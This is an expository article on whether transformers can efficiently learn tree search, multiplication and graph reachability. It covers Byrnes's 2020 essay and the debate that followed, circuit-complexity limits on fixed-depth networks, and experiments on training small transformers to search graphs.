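# Sample efficiency and architectural limits of transformers: tree search, multiplication and matrix calculation

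## The argument and the terms it needs

A transformer is a type of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Such a model takes in text as a sequence of small units, passes them through a fixed stack of processing steps and predicts the next unit. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, showed how much transformers improve with more size and data, and researchers have disagreed ever since about how far the gains go. Some expect larger transformers to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly a person's range of abilities. Others object that transformers handle certain computations so inefficiently, and need so much data to learn, that no practical increase in size would be enough. The usual examples of such computations are tree search, the exact multiplication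 of long numbers, and calculations with matrices (rectangular arrays of numbers).

### Byrnes's argument of 2020

Steven Byrnes's *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020) is an early and fairly explicit statement of the objection. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations of the game and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. Engineers programmed this search into AlphaZero; it was not something a network learned during training.

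A network could in principle learn the search instead. Byrnes granted that a generic recurrent network, one that feeds its own state back into itself, can emulate any algorithm, but he argued that it would do so inefficiently. The hardware's highly parallel arithmetic would have to imitate a serial computer, which carries out one instruction after another, and the serial computer would have to imitate a tree search that could have run in parallel directly on the hardware. He guessed, without a calculation, that this might be a million times less efficient than code written for the purpose, a gap too wide for a year or two of faster chips to close. He also doubted that training would find the search at all. His example concerns a recurrent network, not a transformer.

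Byrnes then considers an objection based on the "Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Byrnes agrees with Sutton, but notes that a method can be general and use a lot of computation and still be the wrong one for a given problem.

The rest of the essay is about what the right method might be. Byrnes thinks that the human brain understands things by searching through a large collection of generative models, small models that each predict what some part of the world will produce. To recognise a handwritten digit in this way, a system asks how well its model of a "0" would account for the image, then its model of a "1", and so on, and takes the best fit. A longer search can find a better fit, which is why a person who stares at a picture for a minute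 may suddenly see the camouflaged animal in it. Byrnes suggests that GPT-3 learned to approximate this process from the outside, and he suspects three deficiencies in the approximation:

- A transformer needs far more examples than a system built around generative models, so it would struggle to form concepts that people are not already using.
- Its fixed number of layers limits how long it can search or deliberate.
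- Because it imitates one kind of information processing with another, the imitation may break down in unusual cases.

He gave his confidence in these claims as "very low", wrote that he had almost deleted the essay, and was least sure about the unusual cases. He also acknowledged that a neural network combined with something else, such as MCTS or a random-access memory, might reach general intelligence where a network alone would not.

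Byrnes narrowed his opening claim during the discussion. He first wrote that deep neural networks in general cannot do some kinds of information processing without an exorbitant amount of computation. The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that networks already do tree search. He pointed to TreeQN, a network that builds and explores its own small tree with ordinary trainable operations, without anything like a millionfold slowdown. Byrnes accepted that his wording had been too vague and restated the claim to say that for any *specific* architecture, such as GPT-like transformers, some kinds of information processing take an exorbitant amount of computation. This version is much easier to defend, but it is weaker because engineers could change the architecture. It also does not establish that general intelligence needs any of the processing that a given architecture does so inefficiently.

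In 2023 Byrnes added a note at the top of the essay telling readers not to assume that he still agrees with all or even most of it, but he has kept its broad conclusion. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that he does not expect language models to scale to superintelligence, and expects it to come from a different, more brain-like kind of AI. In the discussion under his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he still argues that the number of layers restricts what a model can work out, and that a model must absorb new concepts into its weights before it can build on them. Other participants reply that written notes can overcome the restriction.

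### How a transformer computes and learns

A language model processes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model represents each one as an integer. As AI Engineer's *Transformers and attention* explains, a transformer converts these integers into vectors (lists of numbers), transforms the vectors repeatedly, and then outputs a score for every possible next token.

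Each round of transformation is a layer, which has two steps. First, in a step called attention, the vector at each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the input. In "the bank raised its rates", the vector for "rates" can take in information from "bank", so the model can represent interest rates rather than heart rates. In GPT-like models, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Second, a small network processes the vector at each position separately.

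A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. Within a layer, the computer can process all positions at the same time. The layers have to run in order because each needs the output of the one before, and no result can return to an earlier layer during the same pass. The number of layers, called the depth, therefore sets the number of steps that can happen one after another. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Suppose a problem takes 500 steps, each of which depends on the result of the last. GPT-3 can solve it in one pass only if a single layer can do several steps or if the problem has a shortcut.

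A model can use several passes to reach an answer. Each pass produces a token, which the program adds to the input for the next pass. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes out in this way before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each token adds another pass through the whole stack, so the number of consecutive computational steps grows with the length of the text. However, only the chosen token is passed from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

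The adjustable numbers in the network are its weights (or parameters), and training is the process that sets them. It usually starts from random values. The training program shows the model a piece of text and measures how badly the model predicted each next token. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 a loss of about 0.7. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

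new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

This is gradient descent, and modern training repeats the step an enormous number of times on different pieces of text. Nobody specifies which algorithm the network should use. The method makes small local improvements, and it may never reach a particular set of weights, even one that would do the job perfectly.

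A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. While the model reads, its activations change. These are the temporary numbers that a forward pass produces. Byrnes's complaint about sample efficiency (how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level) concerns only the weights. He had little doubt that GPT-3 could quickly adapt its activations to the text it was reading.

### Tree search

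Tree search explores possible sequences of moves and compares where they lead before choosing a move. For example, in a game with two turns left, White can play A or B, and then Black replies.

| White's move | Black's reply | Points for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 1 (win) |
| A | A2 | 1 (win) |
| A | A3 | 0 (loss) |
| B | B1 | ½ (draw) |
| B | B2 | ½ (draw) |

B is the better move for White. It is worth ½, while A is worth 0 because Black will reply with A3, even though A's other two outcomes are wins for White. A player has to look at the replies to see this, and here there are only five sequences to check. With 30 legal moves at each turn, four turns already give 810,000 sequences, and a program that checked every sequence would soon run out of time as the number of turns grew.

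MCTS copes with this by sampling. It runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position (the root of the tree) and follows moves downwards. At each position a common version of the method picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of points that the move has earned so far for the player to move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the current position, and c is a constant, in theory √2. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term favours moves that the program has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the program adds the position and estimates its worth, in the original method by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then updates the counts along the path.

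Suppose the first four simulations in the example end at A1, B1, A2 and A3. Move A then has 2 points from three tries, and B has ½ from one. The formula gives 1.63 for A and 2.17 for B, so the fifth simulation goes to B, although A has the better average. When later simulations return to A, the program applies the same formula from Black's side and tends to choose A3. After ten simulations, A and B have had five tries each, with averages of 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B. From then on, B gets a growing share of the simulations. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

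AlphaZero replaces the random moves with a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of the final result, called the value. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the policy limits the breadth of the tree, because the search can ignore unlikely moves, and the value limits its depth, because the search can stop before the game ends.

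The search also supplies the network's training data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the program starts with random weights and plays against itself, and gradient descent brings the network's predictions closer to the moves played and the results of the games. Because of the search, the new games are slightly better than those already in the training data, so the network improves, and a better network improves the next round of search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that in the original experiments AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, or 300,000 training steps.

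Byrnes is right that engineers designed the search in AlphaZero, but the example is less clear-cut than it looks. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, attributes much of the program's strength to the quality of its network.

### Four meanings of "inefficient"

The statement that transformers cannot do X efficiently, where X is tree search or multiplication or anything else, may mean any of four things:

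- (a) No setting of the weights does X.
- (b) Weights that do X exist, but training does not find them.
- (c) Training finds them, but only with more data or computing power than anyone can obtain.
- (d) The transformer does X, but at a higher cost than another method.

Anyone making such a claim should also specify which system it applies to. A limit on one forward pass may not hold for a model that writes out a chain of thought, and is even less likely to hold for one that can run a calculator or a chess program.

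Claim (a) is about expressivity, meaning what an architecture could compute with ideal weights. A mathematical proof can establish the claim and a working set of weights can refute it, but failed training runs can do neither. Byrnes's point about the fixed number of layers belongs here. A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* makes it more specific, arguing that in one pass a transformer of depth D can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent on the material it reads, whatever its weights. A proof must also state the network's size, because a big enough network could store the product of every pair of 20-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs, so that network would be impractically large.

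Claim (b) is about learnability, meaning whether gradient descent on the available data finds weights that work. To support it, a researcher needs to show that suitable weights exist and that training fails to find them even when examples are plentiful. Varying the starting weights, the order of the examples and the amount of guidance helps, because a single success under any reasonable conditions refutes the claim. To count as a success, a network must handle longer numbers or deeper trees than those in its training data, since it may have learned a shortcut that works only on inputs like the ones it trained on. Byrnes's doubt that training would ever arrive at MCTS is a claim of this type, and so, more loosely, is his suspicion about unusual cases.

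The evidence for claim (c) is a learning curve. Researchers train models of several sizes on different amounts of data, fit a trend, and compare the amount needed for the target with the amount that exists. Byrnes's example is quantum capacitance, a concept from physics. He was confident that a future GPT would use the concept properly after reading many texts that mention it, but doubted that one good explanation would be enough. An experimenter could test this by removing a concept from the training data and putting the explanations back a few at a time. Comparisons with people are only indirect evidence, because they indicate that a learner can manage with less data but not whether a transformer needs more than exists. Claims (b) and (c) are often hard to tell apart in practice, because a failed run might have succeeded with ten times the data. Since available computing power grows, anyone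 who makes claim (c) should also specify the budget and year they have in mind.

Claim (d) requires comparing the resources each approach needs for equal performance, and the answer depends on whether one counts arithmetic operations, waiting time, money, or the labour of the engineers who write the special-purpose code. Byrnes's factor of a million is a claim of this type, as is Branwen's reply to it in the comments on *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*. Branwen argued that a developer can train a larger network to give the answers that a search would give, and bet that ten to a thousand times more computing power would make up for the missing search in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. He saw the choice between the two approaches as a question of budgets. Another commenter disagreed and cited an experiment in which MuZero, trained on a small 9 × 9 Go board, fell below a program of strong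 amateur level once the researchers removed its search. The experiment shows that search helped that particular network a great deal, but it does not measure the resources needed for a network large enough to do without search, which Byrnes and Branwen were both guessing at. A third commenter observed that needing far more resources would not by itself rule out general intelligence, since people are very slow at multiplying matrices in their heads.

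## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists have proved many results about claims of type (a), and many of these depend on the number of layers. A layer processes all positions at once, so a model with 40 layers takes 40 consecutive steps whether it reads ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

How much the fixed number of layers matters depends on the problem. A person adding up 1,000 numbers does 999 additions one after another, but the additions don't have to be done in sequence. One attention step can average all 1,000 numbers, and multiplying the average by 1,000 gives the total. Following a trail of references looks harder to shorten. If entry 7 in a list points to entry 31, and entry 31 points to entry 4, a reader has to look at entry 31 before going on to entry 4. Theorists want to know which problems have a shortcut like averaging.

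### Circuits of constant depth

Researchers study what a fixed number of layers can compute by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes a row of bits and passes them through gates, simple components that each output one bit, until a last gate gives the answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so a circuit's depth corresponds to the number of layers in a transformer.

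A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Two levels of these gates can determine whether four bits contain an odd number of 1s. Each of the four gates on the first level takes all four bits as input and applies one of the tests in the table below. The output gate checks whether at least three of the four are on.

| 1s in the input | At least 1? | At most 1? | At least 3? | At most 3? | Gates on | Output |
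|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 (even) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 (odd) |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 (even) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 (even) |

The same design works for longer inputs. For 1,000 bits, the first level needs 1,000 gates and the output gate checks whether at least 501 of them output 1, but the circuit still has only two levels.

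TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose number of levels stays the same however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and can simulate threshold gates. Each input length has its own circuit, so theorists usually require that one simple procedure build all the circuits. Without that rule, a designer could build the answers to unsolvable problems into the wiring. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which does not contain even the problem of telling whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even.

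In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. Limited precision here means that the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to record a position in the text, since 11 bits can number all 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 accepted. But it is far too little to store a long text in one value, which unlimited precision would allow. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation had assumed infinite precision.

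The proof shows that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce the arithmetic inside a layer. The hardest part to reproduce is the weighted average over all positions, which requires threshold gates. Stacking the circuits for successive layers still gives a constant-depth circuit, because the number of layers is fixed. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) later tightened the bound by allowing only a weaker procedure for building the circuits.

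Transformers are practical to train at a huge scale because so much of their work can run in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will probably face similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. They also say the restriction might help by narrowing the range of solutions to search during training, though they had no evidence for this.

### Reachability and multiplication

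A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between them, called edges. Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. It is one of the simplest forms of search, since there is no opponent and there are no scores to compare.

Researchers believe that reachability lies outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. The known relations are

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ P

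where L contains the problems that a program can solve with a working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input, and P contains those that it can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey from August 2026, theorists know that AC0 is smaller than TC0 but have not shown that either of the other two steps is strict. It is still possible that TC0 equals P. Reachability is among the hardest problems in L, because a simple procedure can translate any other problem in L into it. If threshold circuits of constant depth could solve it, TC0 and L would be the same class. That would surprise most theorists, and it is the only reason for saying that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve reachability on graphs of every size.

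There is one limit that rests on no conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, studied a chain of lookups in which the result from one table determines where to look in the next. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order and ends with a query that is also needed at each step. Since positions in a GPT-like model cannot draw on later ones, those that hold the tables cannot take the query into account. Chen and colleagues proved that L layers cannot complete a chain of L such steps unless the network is wide, whereas L + 1 layers can do it with a small network. Here, "wide" refers to the product of the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), the size of each head and the number of bits per value. For a prompt of n tokens, the theorem applies when

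heads × head size × bits ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

The exponent is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. If the product on the left is 10,000, which is modest, the theorem rules out a one-layer network only for prompts of at least 10⁶⁴ tokens, and a two-layer network only for prompts of at least 10¹⁰²⁴. The true requirement may be far stricter than the theorem's. The theorem shows that extra width is sometimes a very poor substitute for one more layer, but it doesn't rule out any network that anyone would build.

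Integer multiplication, by contrast, is in TC0, and the schoolbook method suggests why. To multiply 13 by 11 in binary (1101 × 1011), a circuit first multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. It can compute all 16 products at once because none depends on another. It then counts the 1s in each column, which threshold gates do well. From right to left, the counts are 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1. A threshold circuit can then resolve the carries in a fixed number of further levels, however long the numbers are, even though a carry can run from one end of a number to the other. The result is 10001111, or 143.

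The TC0 limit therefore cannot explain why transformers fail to learn multiplication. Chen and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain such failures, and cite experiments in which accuracy fell as the number of elementary steps rose. Their explanation applies at most to a network that carries out a long multiplication as a chain of dependent steps, which multiplication does not require.

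If the number of bits per value stays constant while the input grows without limit, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in AC0, and multiplication is provably not in AC0. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, but 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions, so logarithmic precision is the more realistic assumption for numbers with a few dozen digits.

### Reachability by doubling

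Fixed-depth transformers are believed to be unable to solve reachability on graphs of unlimited size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) found that the number of layers a transformer needs to solve it grows only with the logarithm of the number of vertices.

The method doubles the length of the known paths at each round. Suppose that the network already knows, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most m edges joins them. Then a path of at most 2m edges leads from i to j exactly when some vertex k satisfies both conditions:

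- a path of at most m edges leads from i to k
- a path of at most m edges leads from k to j

In a chain of eight edges that runs from A through B, C, D, E, F, G and H to I, the network starts with only the single edges. The first round finds paths of two edges, including A to C, C to E, E to G and G to I. The second round joins these into A to E and E to I, and the third joins those into A to I. With 1,024 vertices, no path needs more than 1,023 edges, so ten rounds are enough. A method that followed one edge at a time would need up to 1,023 rounds.

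The network has a position for every pair of vertices and another for every triple (i, k, j). In each round, one layer checks all the triples at once, and the next layer records for every pair whether any middle vertex k worked. Before the first round, 17 layers work out which pair or triple each position stands for and enter the single edges, and after the last round one layer reads off the answer. For n vertices, this takes

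18 + 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Merrill and Sabharwal turn the formula round into a corollary: a transformer with d layers can solve reachability on any graph with at most 2^((d−20)/2) vertices. For 40 layers this gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024 vertices. The corollary is slightly cautious, because it allows for the rounding. By the exact formula, 1,024 vertices need 38 layers, and 40 layers can handle 2,048.

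The construction is one example of a shortcut that a forward pass can take despite its limited depth. It needs only nine rounds and 36 layers to follow a chain of 500 edges, rather than 500 consecutive steps. GPT-3's 96 layers would be enough for 2³⁸ vertices, about 275 billion. Byrnes was right that the number of layers limits how long a network can search in one pass, but for this kind of search the limit rises exponentially with depth.

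The construction needs about n³ positions for a graph with n vertices. The input table takes n² tokens, one for each pair of vertices, and the triples need n³ more. The construction supplies these as padding tokens, which are blank symbols that serve only as working space. A graph with 1,024 vertices needs about 1.07 billion padding tokens, and each attention head may have to compare a large share of them with one another. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the most text that a real model accepts, which would be enough for a graph of only 63 vertices. An ordinary search program reads each of the roughly one million entries in the 1,024-vertex table at most once.

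The construction refutes claim (a) for graphs of moderate size and supports claim (d), at least for this method. Merrill and Sabharwal wanted to prove that suitable weights exist and did not look for the most efficient ones.

More width cannot replace the extra layers, because a fixed-depth transformer provably stays inside TC0 even if its vectors or its padding grow as any fixed power of the input length. Width alone would have to grow faster than every such power to take the transformer outside TC0. Letting the model write out a chain of thought adds power only if the number of written steps grows faster than the logarithm of the input length.

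### Padding and looping

Until 2025, the TC0 result was only an upper bound, and nobody knew whether transformers with padding could solve every problem in the class. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that they can, provided that the padding may grow as any fixed power of the input length. London and Kanade used a different method to reach a similar result in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025). They wrote the description of a threshold circuit into the vectors that mark each token's position.

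Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses the fact that every problem in TC0 can be described by a logical formula whose variables stand for positions in the input. For example, a formula might be true when, for most pairs of positions i and j, the tokens at i and j are the same. With k variables and an input of n tokens, there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to the variables, and each assignment gets its own padding token. One layer evaluates the simplest parts of the formula at every padding token at once, and later layers combine the results. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, which does not change with the length of the input.

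It follows that some fixed-depth transformer with enough padding multiplies integers of any length correctly. It is less clear whether a fixed-depth transformer without padding can compute everything in TC0. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that it cannot if its internal values grow only slowly with the input. Attention compares pairs of positions, so the parallel work in a layer grows roughly as the square of the input length, while the size of some TC0 circuits grows as the cube or a higher power.

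A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it gives an answer, which gives it more depth, and so more consecutive steps, without more weights. The reachability construction works this way, repeating a block of two layers once per round. For any whole number d ≥ 1, looped transformers with padding and a number of repetitions proportional to (log n)ᵈ solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows as (log n)ᵈ. Together these classes make up NC, the problems that a parallel computer can solve very quickly if it has enough processors. Logarithmic depth is also enough to evaluate a logical expression or multiply a long series of matrices. Problems that appear to be inherently sequential stay out of reach however large d is, unless NC equals P.

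Svete and colleagues then tested how much these results depend on the details of the mathematical model. They compared two kinds of attention and varied the width, the precision and how the network may change with input length. Once each position has enough bits to record where it is in the input, only depth and precision make a difference.

| Depth | Constant precision | Precision that grows with log n |
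|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | AC0 | TC0 |
| Layers repeated about (log n)ᵈ times | ACᵈ | TCᵈ |

ACᵈ is TCᵈ without majority gates. Adding width or increasing precision beyond log n does not add computational power. All of these results assume generous padding and do not establish how little a particular problem needs. They therefore leave open whether reachability can be solved with less padding, which is the largest requirement of the reachability construction.

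According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0, and the bound is close to exact if the network's vectors may grow with the input. Proving stronger limits without relying on conjectures may be very difficult for transformers in which each position can draw on all the others, because strong limits for these networks would imply new limits for circuits, which complexity theorists have long struggled to prove. Chen and colleagues avoided this obstacle only by using the one-way attention of GPT-like models. When they lifted that restriction, the number of layers needed for a chain of L lookups fell to about log L.

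### Real networks and training

The limits on fixed-depth transformers concern inputs that grow without bound, and they do not specify the input size at which a particular network starts to fail. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer might easily solve small instances of the problems these limits rule out. The limits also concern exact solutions, so a network that fails on a few unusual graphs and handles all the others correctly does not contradict them.

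The positive results depend on idealised networks. The reachability construction divides attention equally among the positions with the highest score and gives none to the others. Ordinary attention always leaves a little weight on the other positions. It can come close to the ideal at any given length, but the same weights become less accurate as the text gets longer. Some attention heads must also see later positions, which GPT-like models do not allow, although extra padding can make up for this. Svete and colleagues assume fixed-point arithmetic, in which neighbouring values are always the same distance apart. They warn that their results, especially the upper limits, may not carry over to floating-point arithmetic, where the spacing changes with the size of the number. Language models are usually trained and run in floating-point arithmetic.

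None of these theorems is about learning, so claims of type (b) remain open. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting the formal results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* directly compares theory with experiment on one task, which is related to reachability. Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers to keep track of five objects as they were shuffled. Each token stood for one rearrangement, and the network had to give the combined effect of all those so far. Theory predicts that a fixed-depth network can do this only up to a certain length, and that each doubling of the length takes about four extra layers, or eight if the network repeats the same block. They used 100 million training sequences, varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers, and recorded the longest sequence on which the best of several runs still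 reached 95 per cent accuracy. In the experiment, each doubling took 4.8 extra layers.

Widening the network helped far less than adding layers. With the depth held at six layers, each doubling of the width added about seven tokens to the length that the network could handle. On the fitted trend, 24 layers are enough for roughly 310 tokens, whereas a six-layer network would need vectors with more than 10¹⁴ entries to reach the same length. That width is extrapolated from four widths, none above 1,024, so only its general direction can be trusted. On this task, training found solutions that used almost as few layers as the theory allows. But the networks received the correct answer after every token, which is much more guidance than a model gets when it sees only a graph and the final answer.

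## Learning to search a graph

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers to search graphs and gave them only one correct answer for each graph. The constructions in the previous section show that suitable weights exist, so these experiments mainly address whether training finds such weights (claim (b)) and how much training that takes (claim (c)).

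### The task and the training data

The network receives a list of edges in random order, a start vertex and a goal vertex. It has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The graph is directed and has no cycles, and the goal is always reachable from the start.

The same task can be written as a simple logical proof. In one of Saparov and colleagues' examples, the rules are that mammals have fur, anything with fur sheds, mammals and birds are warm-blooded, and anything warm-blooded can shiver. Given that Alice is a mammal, the solver must prove that she can shiver. Each rule is an edge, and the correct next step is "warm-blooded".

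The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, the number of steps that a solver must explore from the start to tell the right next vertex from a wrong one. It is the smaller of two lengths:

- the length of the path from the start to the goal
- the length of the longest other path that leaves the start and does not meet the first one again

In the example, the path through "warm-blooded" to "can shiver" and the path through "has fur" to "sheds" each have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. If nothing followed from having fur, the lookahead would be 1, because a solver would reach the dead end after one step.

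The networks had the same basic design as GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, but with only six layers and one attention head in each. Unlike in GPT-2, every position could draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. A program generated new graphs throughout training, so the supply of data was practically unlimited. Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating the graphs:

- **Naïve:** The program places the vertices in a line and adds random edges that all point to the right. The lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occur.
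- **Star:** Several chains of equal length lead away from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.
- **Balanced:** The program chooses a lookahead, with every value equally likely. It builds a chain of that length from the start to the goal, and other branches that are at least as long. It then adds a chain that leads into the start, and some vertices with random edges. Without these additions, the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge, and a network could exploit such regularities instead of searching.

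Each network trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices. The one trained on naïve graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some such examples. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs and less well on naïve ones. Only the network trained on balanced graphs was almost perfect on all three types, at lookaheads of up to 20. When Saparov and colleagues limited the balanced training data to lookaheads of 12 or less, the network could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher.

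### Merging paths

Saparov and colleagues also worked out how the successful networks find their answers. The vector for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the network expands this set by adding a copy of the set stored for a vertex at its boundary. It does this for all vertices at once, so the reach of a set can double from one layer to the next.

One example is a chain of eight vertices, with edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on up to 8. The table shows what three of the vertices store if every merge is as large as possible.

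| Stage | Vertex 1 copies from | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 3 | Set at vertex 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 |
| After layer 3 | 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| After layer 4 | 5 | 1 to 8 | 3 to 8 | 5 to 8 |

The fourth layer merges vertex 1's set, which ends at 5, with vertex 5's set, which ends at 8. After m layers, a set can extend over 2^(m−1) edges, so four layers are enough for the seven edges of this chain, and six could cover 32. If vertex 1 had a second branch, the network could choose between its neighbours by checking which neighbour's set contains the goal. The sets can also run backwards, recording the vertices from which a given vertex can be reached. One trained network worked backwards from the goal in this way, while another showed a mixture of both directions.

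The doubling resembles Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but it needs no padding tokens because each vertex's vector stores a whole set. A set drawn from n vertices can take up to n bits, so the vectors must get wider as the graph grows.

To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues altered one attention weight at a time and recorded how much the network's answer changed. They then replaced individual vertices in the input to find what information each important weight depended on. This let them reconstruct the sequence of copying steps behind an answer. Path merging could account for almost all of the trained networks' answers on 2,000 graphs, 100 for each lookahead. When they applied the same analysis to an untrained network, they did not find the algorithm. They acknowledge that the trained networks may also use other methods on some graphs.

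The merges were often smaller than they could have been, because the networks had more layers than the training graphs required and could reach the right answer without doubling the sets every time. Saparov and colleagues say this is why the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 failed beyond 14, even though it had learned a real search algorithm.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

Training succeeded much less often as the graphs grew, and hardly any runs succeeded on the largest ones. Saparov and colleagues kept the network at eight layers and raised the maximum number of vertices. At each size, they trained 14 networks with different random starting weights on 236 million examples, and counted a run as successful if the network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on its training data.

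They then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and tried networks of very different sizes, with four runs for each. The larger networks reached a plateau sooner, at a loss of about 1, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.37 for the correct vertex. But size had no clear effect on how many examples a network needed to leave the plateau and find the full solution. GPT-like networks showed the same pattern.

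Saparov and colleagues conclude in their introduction that "future transformer-based models will not solve the search task with standard training". They are more cautious in their closing discussion, where they say that much larger networks might still learn to search, and that training on easy graphs before hard ones, or using a looped transformer, might help.

The evidence supports only the cautious version. All of the networks were very small by the standards of language models, and training on a fixed number of examples can't show whether a network will never learn or just needs more training. A six-layer network had learned to search graphs of up to 41 vertices after 883 million examples in larger batches. The results refute claim (a) for graphs of that size and show that larger graphs require more training, but they don't include a fitted curve for estimating how much training a graph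 of 1,000 vertices would need.

Whether a larger network helps also depends on the kind of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) used one fixed graph per experiment and never showed it to the network. Each training example gave two vertices and stated whether a path led from the first to the second, and the network had to work out the answer for new pairs. This is closer to how a language model learns facts about causes and effects from scattered texts.

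Four-layer networks learned well on grids, where all edges run in the direction of increasing coordinates, and larger networks did better. A network can solve a grid by learning the coordinates of each vertex, since a path exists exactly when no coordinate decreases. Graphs made of many separate chains were much harder, and extra size did not help as much. Roy and Saparov attribute this to the lack of an equally simple set of coordinates. One number per vertex is not enough for the two chains A→B→C and D→E→F, but two are enough if A, B and C take (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F take (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Both numbers then rise along each chain, and one always falls when moving from one chain to the other. The same scheme works for any number of chains, so the difficulty seems to be finding the coordinates during training.

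### Searching one step at a time

A network that looks ahead in a single pass has to do the whole search internally. Saparov and colleagues therefore tested whether the task becomes easier when the search is spread over several steps. They used depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, returns to the most recent vertex with an unexplored branch, and continues from there. The network received the graph and the list of vertices visited so far, and had to output the next vertex to visit.

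Three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested, which fits the expectation that each step needs little depth, but larger graphs took more training. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger networks learned from fewer examples than small ones but used more computation in total, because they needed many more arithmetic operations for each example. A larger network would therefore suit someone short of data but not someone short of computing power.

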